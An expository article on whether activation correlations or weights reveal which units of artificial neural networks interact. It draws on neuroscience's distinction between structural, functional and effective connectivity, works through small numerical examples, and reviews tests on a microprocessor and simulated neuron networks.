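# Functional and Structural Connectivity in Artificial Neural Networks: Do Activation Correlations or Weights Show Which Units Interact?

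## What does it mean for two units to be connected?

An artificial neural network is a program built from many simple units, each of which computes a number from the numbers it receives. Structural connectivity describes which units feed into which others, and how strongly. Functional connectivity describes which units tend to be active on the same inputs. Both terms come from neuroscience, where anatomists trace nerve fibres and physiologists correlate recordings. Researchers now use both as evidence about which units of an artificial network work together, but the two often give different results. Two units can rise and fall together although neither affects the other, and a large weight can join two units that never influence one another in practice.

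### Units, weights and activations

In a feedforward network, the simplest kind, units are arranged in layers. A unit takes the outputs of the layer before it, multiplies each by a number called a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function. A common function is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The function's output is the unit's activation. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed while the activations change from one input to the next.

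Four units are enough to show most of the difficulties. Put unit A in the first layer, B and C in the second, and D in the third. A is 1 on half of the inputs and 0 on the rest. B and C each copy A, through a weight of 1. D adds B and C, subtracts 1 and applies the ReLU:

D = max(0, B + C − 1)

So D is 1 when B and C are both 1, and 0 otherwise.

Today's language models are transformers, whose layout is less tidy. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each one. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Researchers say that a layer "reads from" the stream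 and "writes to" it. Attention layers consist of several attention heads, which run in parallel and carry information from one token's vector to another's. They alternate with MLP layers, small feedforward networks that process each token separately and whose units are called neurons. Because the layers communicate only by adding to the stream, a head in layer 20 can respond to what a neuron added in layer 1. No single weight connects the two, but the product of the matrices along the path between them acts as one, and Elhage and colleagues call it a virtual weight.

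A unit may be a neuron, an attention head or a channel of an image network (one filter applied across the whole picture). It may also be a feature, which is a direction in activation space meant to represent one property of the input, such as being written in French. Researchers began using features because single neurons are often hard to interpret. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things.

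One proposed explanation is superposition, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, define as a network's representing more features than it has dimensions. In the standard model the activation vector h is a weighted sum of feature directions,

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d

where f₁ is the strength of the first feature on the current input and w₁ is its direction. A space of m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to one another, so if d is larger than m some of them must overlap. Take three features in a plane, with directions of length 1 set 120 degrees apart. Projecting h onto w₁ to recover the first feature gives f₁ − ½f₂ − ½f₃. The two unwanted terms are interference. They vanish whenever the other features are zero, which makes the arrangement cheap as long as each feature is rare. Superposition is not the only route to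 polysemantic neurons, though: as Shi and colleagues point out, features at right angles to each other produce them too, if their directions do not line up with the neurons.

A transformer's residual stream is likely to be crowded. Elhage and colleagues note that an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, a hundred neurons per dimension have therefore already written to the stream, and about as many have yet to read from it.

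To find features, researchers train a second model on the first. A sparse autoencoder re-expresses a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. A transcoder replaces the layer by learning to predict its output from its input. It uses a large set of units, only a few of which are active at once, and these units serve as the features. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) describes a prompt on which a model predicts the word "red" and transcoder features take the place of several active neurons. A combination of four neurons could reproduce the output weights of two such features. This is a single case, but it shows how a graph of neurons and a graph of features can differ for the same model and sentence, so researchers have to choose the units before they can determine whether two of them are connected.

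### Three kinds of connectivity

Neuroscientists needed separate words because they could record from neurons but not see how they were wired. Their basic tool was the cross-correlogram, which counts how often one neuron fires at a given delay from another. A peak can appear because the stimulus drives both neurons, because an unobserved neuron feeds both, or because one connects to the other. Aertsen, Gerstein and colleagues (1989), in *Dynamics of Neuronal Firing Correlation*, acknowledged that no analysis of spike trains can identify a unique circuit. They used "effective connectivity" to mean the simplest circuit that would reproduce the recordings, which represented a whole class of circuits that would do so equally well.

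Two years later Aertsen and Gerstein, in *Dynamic Aspects of Neuronal Cooperativity*, described recordings from the visual cortex of a cat while it was shown a moving bar of light. The pattern of correlations among eight neurons depended on which way the bar moved, even after a correction for the stimulus's direct effect on each cell. Between some neurons the correlation also changed within tens of milliseconds, far faster than the changes usually associated with learning. They concluded that structural connectivity, which is nearly fixed, should be distinguished from "functional (or effective)" connectivity, which is not. They did not yet distinguish functional from effective connectivity.

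Sporns (2007), in *Brain connectivity*, credits the distinction between structural, functional and effective connectivity to a 1994 paper by the neuroscientist Karl Friston. Friston, Moran and Seth (2013), in *Analysing connectivity with Granger causality and dynamic causal modelling*, define functional connectivity as statistical dependence between two neural systems and effective connectivity as the influence that one exerts over the other. Researchers can report a dependence without claiming anything about its cause, but to estimate an influence from recordings they have to assume an explicit causal model.

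All three also apply to artificial networks. Structural connectivity is how strongly the weights allow one unit to influence another, and anyone with the weights can compute it without running the network. For attention heads, *Transformer Connectomics* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) measures how closely the directions one head writes in align with the directions a later head reads.

Functional connectivity is statistical dependence between two units' activations over a set of inputs. It is usually measured with the Pearson correlation, the covariance of the two activations divided by the product of their standard deviations, which ranges from −1 to 1. Li and colleagues measure the length of each attention head's output vector at every token of a large body of text, then correlate these lengths between heads. The correlations depend on the chosen text as well as on the model.

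Effective connectivity is the change in one unit caused by changing another, on given inputs. Researchers can measure it much more easily in artificial networks than in brain imaging, because they can set a unit to a new value, run the network again and see how the other unit changes.

Sporns notes that a table of correlations is symmetric, while tables of structural and effective connectivity generally are not. The correlation of B with D is the same as that of D with B, so a table of correlations contains no information about direction.

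The three differ in the four-unit network. B, C and D equal A on every input, so all six pairs of units have a correlation of exactly 1.

| Pair | Weight | Correlation | Effect of switching the first unit off when A is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1 | 1 | B falls to 0 |
| A, C | 1 | 1 | C falls to 0 |
| B, D | 1 | 1 | D falls to 0 |
| C, D | 1 | 1 | D falls to 0 |
| A, D | none | 1 | D falls to 0, by way of B and C |
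| B, C | none | 1 | C does not change |

Reid, Headley and colleagues (2019) object to this usage in *Advancing functional connectivity research from association to causation*. They argue that people who compute correlations between brain regions want to know about causal interaction, so "functional connectivity" should name that interaction, with correlation as one imperfect way of detecting it. At least one of them would drop the term. Their complaint about practice is fair, since readers do infer causation from correlation. But Li and colleagues applied the term to transformers in its statistical sense, which describes what people actually compute.

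### Direct, indirect and joint influence

A affects D only through B and C. Switching A off takes D from 1 to 0, but changing A while holding B and C fixed leaves D unchanged. The direct effect of A on D, meaning the influence that passes through no third unit in the chosen graph, is therefore zero. In a graph that left out B and C, the same influence would count as direct. In a transformer, direct and indirect effects usually occur together, because a head can affect a much later head straight through the residual stream and also through the layers in between.

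Two units can be correlated without influencing each other directly. *On nodes and modes in resting state fMRI*, a brain-imaging paper, gives a simple example. If one node influences a second and the second influences a third, all three become statistically dependent. A sparse set of influences can therefore produce a dense set of correlations. According to Reid and colleagues, a significant correlation supports only the conclusion that two regions interact, directly or through others and in an unknown direction, or that both interact with some other region.

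How much one unit influences another also depends on the input. When A is 1, switching B off takes D from 1 to 0. When A is 0, switching B on leaves D at 0, because C is still 0 and D is 1 only when B and C are both 1. The weight between B and D is 1 in both cases, but switching B changes D on only half of the inputs.

This brings in another sense of "interact". People who ask which units interact may mean that one drives another, as A drives B. They may also mean that two units jointly affect a third in a way that is not the sum of their separate effects, and B and C do exactly this to D. Write D(b, c) for the value of D when someone sets B to b and C to c. The quantity

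D(1,1) − D(1,0) − D(0,1) + D(0,0)

is zero whenever the two effects simply add. Here it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. B and C interact in this joint sense although neither has any effect on the other.

The joint effect of B and C also does not depend on their being correlated. If we disconnect A and set B and C by two independent coin tosses, their correlation drops to zero, but the quantity above is still 1. B and C now each have a correlation of about 0.58 with D. Reid and colleagues observe that in a system of three units, when two uncorrelated units both correlate with the third, both are likely to be causes of it. This pattern does not show how the causes combine, because it would also appear if D were the plain sum B + C, with correlations of about 0.71.

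### Why knowing every weight does not settle the matter

Correlations may still be useful for studying an artificial network, even though its complete wiring diagram is stored in a file. *Discovering Brain Mechanisms Using Network Analysis and Causal Modeling* (Colombo and Weinberger, 2017) quotes the neuroscientist Matteo Carandini's remark that the full wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans*, more than 7,000 connections between 302 neurons, has long been available but hardly lets anyone predict the worm's behaviour.

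The worm's diagram excludes most possible connections. If each of those connections joins a different pair, they cover roughly 8 per cent of the 90,902 possible ordered pairs. Mammalian cortex is more densely connected. *Understanding brain networks and brain organization* (Pessoa, 2014) cites a tracing study of 29 areas of the macaque cortex that found 66 per cent of the possible connections.

In a dense layer of an artificial network, every unit is connected by design to every unit in the layer before, and ordinary training rarely sets a weight to exactly zero. The list of connections therefore reflects only the architecture. It is the same before and after training, and the same for two networks of one design that have learned different tasks. Anything else the weights reveal must come from their sizes and signs, but even a large weight transmits no variation from a unit whose activation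 never changes.

Transformers are no sparser. Li and colleagues analyse Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta with 32 layers of 32 attention heads. Every head can write to the residual stream, which every head in a later layer reads, so 507,904 pairs of heads could be connected.

The remaining 15,872 pairs are heads in the same layer, which are not connected because they run in parallel and none receives another's output. The same holds for B and C and for any two units in one layer of a feedforward network. Physiologists who find a correlation between two cells always have to consider a link between them, but a correlation between units in the same layer must come from common input, an earlier source that drives both, or from properties that tend to occur together in the data. All heads in a transformer layer read the same residual stream, and Li and colleagues report that this inflates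 correlations within a layer by orders of magnitude. They therefore remove the part of each head's activity that the overall size of the stream predicts before they correlate the heads.

A few designs are exceptions to this rule. In a recurrent network, units can send input to one another over successive time steps. Some transcoders keep only a fixed number of the largest activations and set the rest to zero, so increasing one feature's activation can turn off another feature in the same layer even though no weight connects them.

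## When does a correlation match a weight?

A unit sums many inputs, so its correlation with one of them also depends on the others. For a layer without a ReLU, an exact formula for this dependence shows when a correlation can be used in place of a weight.

### The linear case

Let x be the list of a layer's inputs and y the list of its outputs, so that

y = Wx

where the entry in row i and column j of the matrix W is the weight from input j to output i. Suppose that every input averages zero over the dataset. This costs nothing, because shifting a variable does not change its covariances. The covariance of two variables is then the average of their product. Write Σ for the matrix of covariances among the inputs, with their variances along the diagonal. Multiplying both sides of the equation by the inputs and averaging gives

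cov(y, x) = WΣ

For a unit with two inputs, the entry for the second one is

cov(y, x₂) = w₂ var(x₂) + w₁ cov(x₁, x₂)

Only the first term contains the weight from x₂. The second comes from the other input, and a unit with a thousand inputs has 999 such terms. The covariance is guaranteed to equal the weight only when the inputs are uncorrelated, which makes the extra terms vanish, and have unit variance. Even then, the correlation equals the weight divided by the standard deviation of y. For example, two uncorrelated inputs of unit variance with weights 1 and −0.5 have correlations of 0.89 and −0.45 with the output, which preserve the signs and ratio of the weights.

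Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, derived the same relation for classifiers trained on brain recordings, and remarked that real recordings hardly ever meet the condition. Artificial networks break it because their layers create correlations between units. Two first-layer units that read the same pair of uncorrelated inputs with equal variance, one with weights 1 and 0.5 and the other with weights 0.5 and 1, have a correlation of 0.8. In general, the outputs of a linear layer have the covariance matrix WΣWᵀ, where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped. So the second layer usually receives correlated inputs even if the first does not.

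### Three small examples

Take two inputs with unit variance and a correlation of 0.9, and three units that read them with different weights.

| Output | Weight on x₂ | Covariance with x₂ | Correlation with x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| y = x₁ | 0 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| y = x₁ − 0.9x₂ | −0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| y = x₁ − 0.5x₂ | −0.5 | 0.4 | 0.68 |

A graph drawn from these correlations would include a link that does not exist in the first case and miss a strong one in the second. In the third case, it would include the link but give it the wrong sign. Increasing x₂ alone lowers y, but the two rise together because x₁ usually rises with x₂ and has twice the weight.

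How serious the error is depends on why the inputs are correlated. If x₁ and x₂ share a common input, raising x₂ by 1 leaves x₁ unchanged, and y changes by exactly the weight (0, −0.9 or −0.5). If x₂ drives x₁, raising x₂ by 1 also raises x₁ by 0.9, and y changes by 0.9, 0 or −0.5 + 0.9 = 0.4, which are the covariances in the table. This can happen when x₂ is in an earlier layer and the residual stream also carries its output past x₁ to y. So a covariance can be right about the total effect of one unit on another and wrong about the direct effect, and Σ is the same in both wirings.

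Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, write out the general case for three units, each with independent noise of unit variance. Let a be the weight from the first unit to the second, b from the second to the third and c from the first to the third. Then

cov(first, third) = c + ab

cov(second, third) = b + ac + a²b

If c is zero, the first and third units are connected only through the second, but they still have a covariance of ab. If b is zero, the second and third units have no connection, but their shared input from the first gives them a covariance of ac. If c equals −ab, the first unit's direct and indirect effects on the third cancel, leaving them with zero covariance.

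*A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (Marx, Gretton and Mooij, 2020) gives a medical example of cancellation. Contraceptive pills can cause thrombosis directly, but they also prevent pregnancy, which is another cause of thrombosis. If the two effects balance, women who take the pill get thrombosis as often as those who do not. Tests of dependence cannot detect this kind of cancellation, because the same pattern would arise if the pill and thrombosis each affected pregnancy but not each other.

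### Why training produces exact cancellation

Training can by itself find the kind of exact match that the second case in the table requires, between a weight of −0.9 and a correlation of 0.9. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) analyzes a classifier with two inputs. The first contains a signal plus noise, and the second contains only noise, which is correlated with the noise in the first. If the two noises have equal variance and a correlation of 0.9, the best possible linear classifier gives the inputs weights in the ratio 1 to −0.9. It uses the second input only to subtract noise from the first, and its output has zero covariance with the second input.

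A suppressor variable is an input that has little or no correlation with the label but improves a model's predictions by correcting for variation in another input. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) describes a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Baseline blood pressure changes with age, so a good model corrects for age by giving it a weight, although age has no correlation with the disease. A suppressor can even have the largest weight in the model. In an example by Haufe and colleagues, the best linear classifier gives one channel twice the weight of its neighbour, although that channel's correlation with the correct label is 0.04. Including the channel raises the correlation between the classifier's output and the label from 0.83 to 0.92.

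There is a more general reason to expect exact zeros. The best linear prediction of x₁ from x₂ is 0.9x₂, so x₁ − 0.9x₂ is the error left by that prediction, and this error is always uncorrelated with the variable used to make the prediction. A unit that has learned to remove the predictable part of its input will therefore be uncorrelated with the units it uses to remove it.

Haufe et al. and Wilming et al. both conclude that weights are misleading. They want to know which channels contain the signal, and a channel of pure noise can have a large weight. But if the question is which units influence which, the correlation is misleading in the same example, because changing the second input while holding the first fixed would change the output.

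### Recovering the weights by regression

Since cov(y, x) = WΣ, multiplying by the inverse of Σ gives back the weights:

W = cov(y, x) Σ⁻¹

This is ordinary linear regression of each output on all of its inputs at once. In the second case y has a covariance of 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19 with x₁ and 0 with x₂. The inverse of Σ has 1/0.19 on its diagonal and −0.9/0.19 elsewhere, so

w₁ = (0.19 × 1 + 0 × (−0.9)) / 0.19 = 1

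w₂ = (0.19 × (−0.9) + 0 × 1) / 0.19 = −0.9

If x₂ had zero weight, its correlation with x₁ would give it a covariance of 0.9 with y. The covariance is zero, so x₂ must have a nonzero weight that cancels the contribution from x₁.

Partial correlation, which is closely related to regression, is the correlation that remains between two units after subtracting from each what the other units linearly predict. It is a useful measure of strength for noisy data, but in a noise-free linear layer it doesn't show the size of a weight. Once x₁ is accounted for, y is an exact linear function of x₂ in the second and third cases, so the partial correlation is −1 in both, although the weights are −0.9 and −0.5. In the first case, x₁ accounts for all the variation in y, so the partial correlation is undefined.

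Both methods also require a choice of which units to adjust for. Adjusting for all of them is a mistake, because adjusting for a later unit can create a link between two unconnected ones. In the three-unit model of Uhler and colleagues, the dependence left between the first two units after adjusting for the third is proportional to a − bc. Suppose the first two are unconnected, so that a is zero, and the third is their sum plus noise. Their correlation is 0, but their partial correlation given the third is −0.5, because for a given sum, a higher value of one means a lower value of the other.

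An artificial network's architecture gives the order of its units, whereas neuroscientists may not know the order of the units they study. Uhler and colleagues point out that when the order is known, finding the graph becomes a simple estimation problem of regressing each unit on the earlier ones and checking which coefficients are not zero.

Yin, Wei and colleagues apply this idea to transformers in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026). Their method, CircuitLasso, regresses each component on every component the model computes before it, with a penalty that sets small coefficients to exactly zero. They tested it on 16 small transformers that contain known circuits, and on one task with a natural circuit. Its graphs averaged 3.16 wrong edges. A method that estimates the effects of interventions from gradients averaged 2.98 but took three times as long.

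Neither method is very accurate, and they make about the same number of errors. The 16 known circuits have only 3.3 edges each on average. The regression missed 1.90 of these edges and added 0.44 false ones, while the intervention method missed 1.65 and added 0.54. A graph with no edges would have 3.3 errors, compared with 2.3 for the regression.

### When regression fails

Regression requires Σ to have an inverse, and Σ has none if one input is an exact linear combination of the others. If x₂ is a copy of x₁, then y = x₁, y = x₂ and y = 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ all fit the data perfectly. In the four-unit network of the previous section, B and C both copy A, so a regression of D on B and C can divide the effect between them in any way. The true weights are both 1 and add up to 2, but because of the ReLU the fitted coefficients add up to 1.

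Near-copies cause a milder form of the same problem. For two inputs with correlation r, the sampling variance of each coefficient is 1/(1 − r²) times what it would be if the inputs were uncorrelated. This factor is about 5 at a correlation of 0.9, 50 at 0.99 and 500 at 0.999. Anything the linear model leaves out acts as noise, and the factor magnifies its effect on the variance.

Superposition makes exact redundancy unavoidable for features that researchers read out linearly. When three feature directions are 120 degrees apart in a plane, the projections r₁, r₂ and r₃ of any activation vector onto them sum to zero. A later unit that computes r₁ therefore also computes −r₂ − r₃. No amount of data can distinguish these descriptions, because both specify the same weights on the underlying vector. CircuitLasso would select r₁ because its penalty favors simpler graphs, but the simpler graph may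 not match how the model uses its features.

The features of a sparse autoencoder pass through a nonlinear function, which breaks such exact dependences, but the number of samples then limits what the regression can determine. Yin and colleagues applied their method to GPT-2 small, an early language model, with 32,768 features per layer and 8,551 sentences. With fewer observations than inputs, an unpenalised regression can fit the data perfectly in infinitely many ways. Their graph, fitted with the penalty, contains a path from a feature for hunger and thirst in layer 11 to a feature for words ending in "-self" in layer 12. They regard this path as spurious and suspect that the two concepts simply occur in the same sentences. Their procedure also averages each feature over all the tokens of a sentence, so features that respond to different words can look active together. *The dynamics of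 neural codes in biological and artificial neural networks* (2024) mentions that estimates from brain recordings have a similar bias and tend to link highly correlated but unconnected neurons.

Leaving a unit unrecorded can bias the weights that regression estimates for the other units, and collecting more data does not remove this bias. If nobody records x₂ in the second case, regression gives x₁ a coefficient of 0.19, although its weight is 1. If nobody records x₁ in the first case, x₂ gets a coefficient of 0.9, although its weight is 0.

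*Predicting how and when hidden neurons skew measured synaptic interactions* (Brinkman, Rieke and colleagues, 2017) derives an approximate formula for spiking neurons, in which the measured interaction between two recorded neurons is the true one plus a correction for every path from the first to the second through unrecorded neurons. In one example, neuron 1 excites neurons 2 and 3, and neuron 3 inhibits neuron 2. If neuron 3 is not recorded, neuron 1 appears to excite neuron 2 and then inhibit it, although the direct connection only excites. The paper also constructs two different circuits whose measured interactions are nearly identical. The formula leaves out fluctuations in the input from hidden neurons, so it does not describe the false links that an unrecorded common input can produce.

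Researchers can record every neuron in an artificial network, but a graph of features is still incomplete because an autoencoder never reconstructs a layer's activations perfectly. Yin and colleagues cite this reconstruction error as one reason not to treat their graphs as complete causal models.

### Exclusive-or

A correlation measures only how well a straight line relates two variables. Suppose that x is distributed symmetrically around zero and y is its absolute value, which two ReLU units can compute. The correlation is zero, although x determines y completely. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and it detects dependence of any shape. But it does not remove the limitations of analyzing units two at a time.

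To see why, disconnect A in the four-unit network, set B and C by independent coin tosses and add a fifth unit

E = B + C − 2D

| B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

E is 1 when exactly one of B and C is 1, a function called exclusive-or. E is 1 half of the time whether B is 0 or 1, so B alone carries no information about E, and neither does C. Together they carry one bit, which determines E completely. Both have a weight of 1 into E, and switching either one always changes E. But switching B on raises E when C is 0 and lowers it when C is 1, so the two effects average to zero.

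A regression of E on B and C gives coefficients of zero for both. If the regression also includes D, it recovers the weights 1, 1 and −2 exactly, because E is a linear function of the three. Any unit's value before its ReLU is likewise a linear function of the activations that feed it, so regression recovers the weights if it includes all of those activations and none is a linear combination of the others. This is little help in practice, since anyone with that much access can read the weights directly. Researchers use regression for units several layers apart, or for features, where the relation is no longer linear.

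One remedy, which Marx and colleagues propose, is to test each unit against two others at a time. This detects exclusive-or but not parity functions of three or more inputs, which output 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1. If the inputs are independent coin tosses, the output of such a function is independent of any two of them. *High-Order Markov Blanket Discovery via a k-Order Relaxation of the Faithfulness Assumption* (2026) extends the search to larger groups, but the number of groups grows quickly with their size. In a model with 1,024 attention heads, each head would have to be tested against more than 520,000 pairs of other heads, or nearly 178 million triples.

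The same paper acknowledges that such functions may not be common in nature. B and E are also independent only if C is 1 on exactly half of inputs. If C is 1 on 60 per cent of inputs, their correlation is −0.2.

### The faithfulness assumption

If we infer that no link joins two units because they are independent, we assume what researchers in causal inference call faithfulness. A dataset's distribution is faithful to a graph of influences if its only independences, with or without adjustment for other units, are those the graph forces. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, sums up this assumption as "no causation without correlation". Exclusive-or and the second case in the table of examples both violate it.

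Defenders of the faithfulness assumption argue that violations require a coincidence, because weights drawn at random would have zero probability of cancelling exactly. Uhler and colleagues accept this but show that it offers little protection in practice, because a finite dataset cannot distinguish a small correlation from none. Weights that produce correlations close to zero make up a large share of all possible weights, even in a graph of ten nodes with two neighbours each, where only correlations smaller than 0.01 count as close to zero. The share grows as graphs become larger and denser, and the layers of a neural network are very dense.

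The argument from chance also fails when something has adjusted the weights to the data. Kennaway gives the example of a controller, such as a thermostat, that holds a variable steady against outside disturbances. In a simulation, the controller's output had a correlation of 0.002 with the variable it controlled, although each acted directly on the other. Its correlation with the disturbance was −0.999, although the two were connected only through the controlled variable. The pattern remained when the parameters were changed, because a controller that works well removes the correlation between its output and the variable it controls. A feedforward network has no such loop while it runs, but training is a similar loop, because it keeps adjusting the weights until the noise in the output is as small as possible. In the classifier of Wilming and colleagues, this leads to an exact cancellation.

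Trained networks can also violate faithfulness because they are deterministic. When one layer feeds a second and the second feeds a third, the first layer's activations fix those of the second, so once the first layer is known, the second adds no information about the third. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) uses a chain of this kind to show that a standard algorithm becomes unreliable. The algorithm removes a link whenever some adjustment makes the two variables independent, so here it would remove the link between the second layer and the third.

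Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024), in *Factored space models*, show that the difficulty is general. When some variables are exact functions of others, there is usually no graph whose structure matches the independences in the data. Their example is a list of numbers, the mean of the list and a noisy copy of the mean. The copy is independent of the list once the mean is known, and independent of the mean once the list is known, but it depends on the two together. No graph of the usual kind implies both independences and still allows this dependence.

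Noise in the units would make it easier to infer weights from correlations. *Correlated fluctuations in strongly-coupled binary networks beyond equilibrium* (2015) shows that in a linear system whose units fluctuate randomly over time, the covariances and their rate of change at zero delay determine every connection exactly. But a feedforward network produces the same activations whenever it receives the same input, so all variation in its activations comes from the dataset.

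According to *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?* (2024), nobody can test faithfulness without knowing the graph. Researchers know the graph of an artificial network, so they can check directly whether strongly connected units are uncorrelated. They also know the order of computation, so they can regress a unit on everything that feeds it without assuming faithfulness. But they do assume it when they threshold a table of correlations and treat pairs below the threshold as unconnected.

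### The same weights on different data

The covariance cov(y, x) = WΣ depends on the dataset through Σ. The table shows the unit y = x₁ − 0.5x₂ on four datasets whose inputs have unit variance but different correlations. The last column gives the coefficient of x₁ when y is regressed on x₁ alone.

| Correlation of x₁ with x₂ | Covariance of y with x₂ | Correlation of y with x₂ | Coefficient of x₁ without x₂ |
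|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0 | −0.5 | −0.45 | 1 |
| −0.9 | −1.4 | −0.95 | 1.45 |

With a weight of −0.5, the correlation is strongly positive on one dataset, absent on another and strongly negative on a third. Exclusive-or is a more extreme case, because the correlation between B and E is 1 on inputs where C is 0, since E equals B, and −1 where C is 1, since E is the opposite of B. In an equal mixture of the two, the correlation is 0.

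Researchers could feed a network uncorrelated noise of unit variance. In a linear first layer, the covariance between each input and each unit would then equal the weight connecting them. But deeper layers would still receive correlated inputs, as explained at the start of this section. The results would also describe the network's behavior on inputs that it never receives in use.

Fitting the same regression to several datasets can show whether it leaves something out. A regression of y on both x₁ and x₂ gives coefficients of 1 and −0.5 on all four datasets, while a regression on x₁ alone gives a different coefficient each time. If the coefficients change from one large dataset to another, the regression has left out a unit or a nonlinearity. Stable coefficients are weaker evidence that nothing is missing, because datasets with the same correlations among their inputs can give the same wrong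 coefficients.

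## What happened when the method was tested on systems with known wiring?

The formulas in the previous section show when correlation and regression can fail, but not how often they do. Researchers have tried these methods on a computer chip, simulated networks of neurons and a small worm, all of which had connections they could check.

### A microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers such as the Apple I. Another team had already photographed the chip and reconstructed its 3,510 transistors and their connections accurately enough to run video games in simulation. Jonas and Kording recorded every transistor, without noise, while the simulated chip started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

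"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" treated each transistor's switch from off to on as a spike, like the firing of a neuron. Among 64 transistors, most pairs had little or no correlation, which would suggest that the transistors work independently. But shuffling the recordings to imitate independent transistors changed how often many of them switched together, so the real transistors were not independent. Exclusive-or can produce a similar pattern. If its two inputs are independent and each is on half the time, its output is uncorrelated with either input, even though the two inputs together determine it.

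They also tried Granger causality, which tests whether adding one signal's past to another's improves predictions of the second signal. They applied it to the average activity of five parts of the chip. The method correctly found that the instruction decoder affects the status bits and that the registers affect the accumulator, where the chip holds results. But with data from Donkey Kong, it also linked two parts of the decoder that work independently, and with data from Pitfall, it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

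Finally, they disabled the transistors one at a time. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect on any game, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three. The other 385 stopped some games but not others. These transistors carry out simple operations, such as addition, that many programs use, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the chip contains "Donkey Kong transistors".

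Jonas and Kording conclude that the methods found real structure but fell far short of explaining how the chip processes information. Their result is mainly about understanding the chip, because they had the complete wiring from the start and did not check pair by pair whether correlated transistors were connected. The tests also covered only the start-up of three games, which uses a narrow range of what the chip can do. The Granger analysis provides the best evidence about which parts interact. It found some real influences, missed one and reported one that does not exist.

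### Simulated recurrent networks

Das and Fiete (2020), in *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly recurrent networks*, tested whether algorithms can recover connections from activity. Medical Xpress' *Study reveals that methods to infer the connectivity of neural circuits* (2020) describes the design, in which simulated neurons formed a ring and the weight between any two depended only on the distance between them. A single number scaled all the weights. The network resembled a sensory circuit when this number was small and a memory circuit when it was large. At large values, the network produced patterns of activity in which many unconnected neurons were correlated.

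In strongly recurrent networks, a wide range of algorithms inferred connections between neurons that were highly correlated but not connected. The errors persisted even with unlimited data from every neuron, so sampling noise and unobserved neurons can't explain them. Das and Fiete attribute them to a mismatch between the network's true dynamics and the model the algorithm fits.

A small example shows why more data does not help. Suppose that x₁ is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2, and that it drives y through a connection that saturates:

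y = min(1, x₁)

A neighbor, x₂, has no connection to y but receives the same saturating input from x₁, plus independent noise with a variance of 1/18. Its correlation with x₁ is 0.77. A linear regression of y on both gives

y ≈ 0.08 + 0.25x₁ + 0.5x₂

The unconnected unit, x₂, gets twice the coefficient of x₁, the unit that determines y, because x₂ follows the same bent curve as y and a straight line in x₁ does not. These are the values for unlimited data, so longer recordings would not correct them. If the regression uses min(1, x₁) in place of x₁, that term's coefficient becomes 1 and x₂'s becomes 0. The error also requires x₁ and x₂ to be correlated. If they were independent, even the model that is linear in x₁ would give x₂ a coefficient of zero. This fits the finding that inference loses the most accuracy in strongly recurrent networks, where correlations are high.

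Strong coupling had led to wrong estimates in an earlier simulation, described in *A Bayesian approach for inferring neuronal connectivity from calcium fluorescent imaging data* (2011). A few "command" neurons drove the rest, and the neurons often fired in synchrony. The recordings therefore contained too few distinct patterns to estimate even the weak connections correctly.

Wiring can be inferred from activity in easier conditions. *Reconstruction of recurrent synaptic connectivity of thousands of neurons* (2015) reports that, under ideal conditions, a statistical model misclassified fewer than 1 per cent of connections in a simulated random network of 1,000 neurons. In *Inferring and validating mechanistic models of neural microcircuits based on spike-train data*, three methods still performed well with only 20 of 1,000 neurons recorded, when one in ten possible connections existed. The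 task was harder when three in ten existed, because the recorded neurons then shared more input from unrecorded ones.

If mismatch is the cause, a more flexible model should make fewer errors. *Self-Supervised Discovery of Neural Circuits in Spatially Patterned Neural Responses* (Yoon, 2025) found that it does, using eight minutes of simulated activity from every neuron in a similar ring of 100. A generalized linear model, which predicts each neuron's firing from a weighted sum of recent spikes, again inferred false connections. Its normalized error was 0.244 when neurons fired on crossing a threshold and 0.238 when they fired at random with a varying probability. A graph neural network, which learned the connections and the dynamics together, reduced these errors to 0.061 and 0.049. The test favored the graph neural network in one respect, because the network assumed that the weight from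 one neuron to another is the same in both directions, which is true of the ring but not of most circuits.

Timing can also distinguish direct from indirect connections. A signal takes time to cross each connection, so a direct connection produces a fast peak in the correlation between two neurons' spike trains, and a path through other neurons produces a slower one. In *Connectivity from activity in spiking neural networks*, Wakhloo and Mizera (2026) prove that in a large class of networks the fastest fluctuations depend almost entirely on the direct connections between the two neurons. They simulated 1,000 neurons, recorded 200 of them for 5.6 hours and estimated the strength of each connection from these fluctuations. They conclude that a network's connections can be recovered from its activity.

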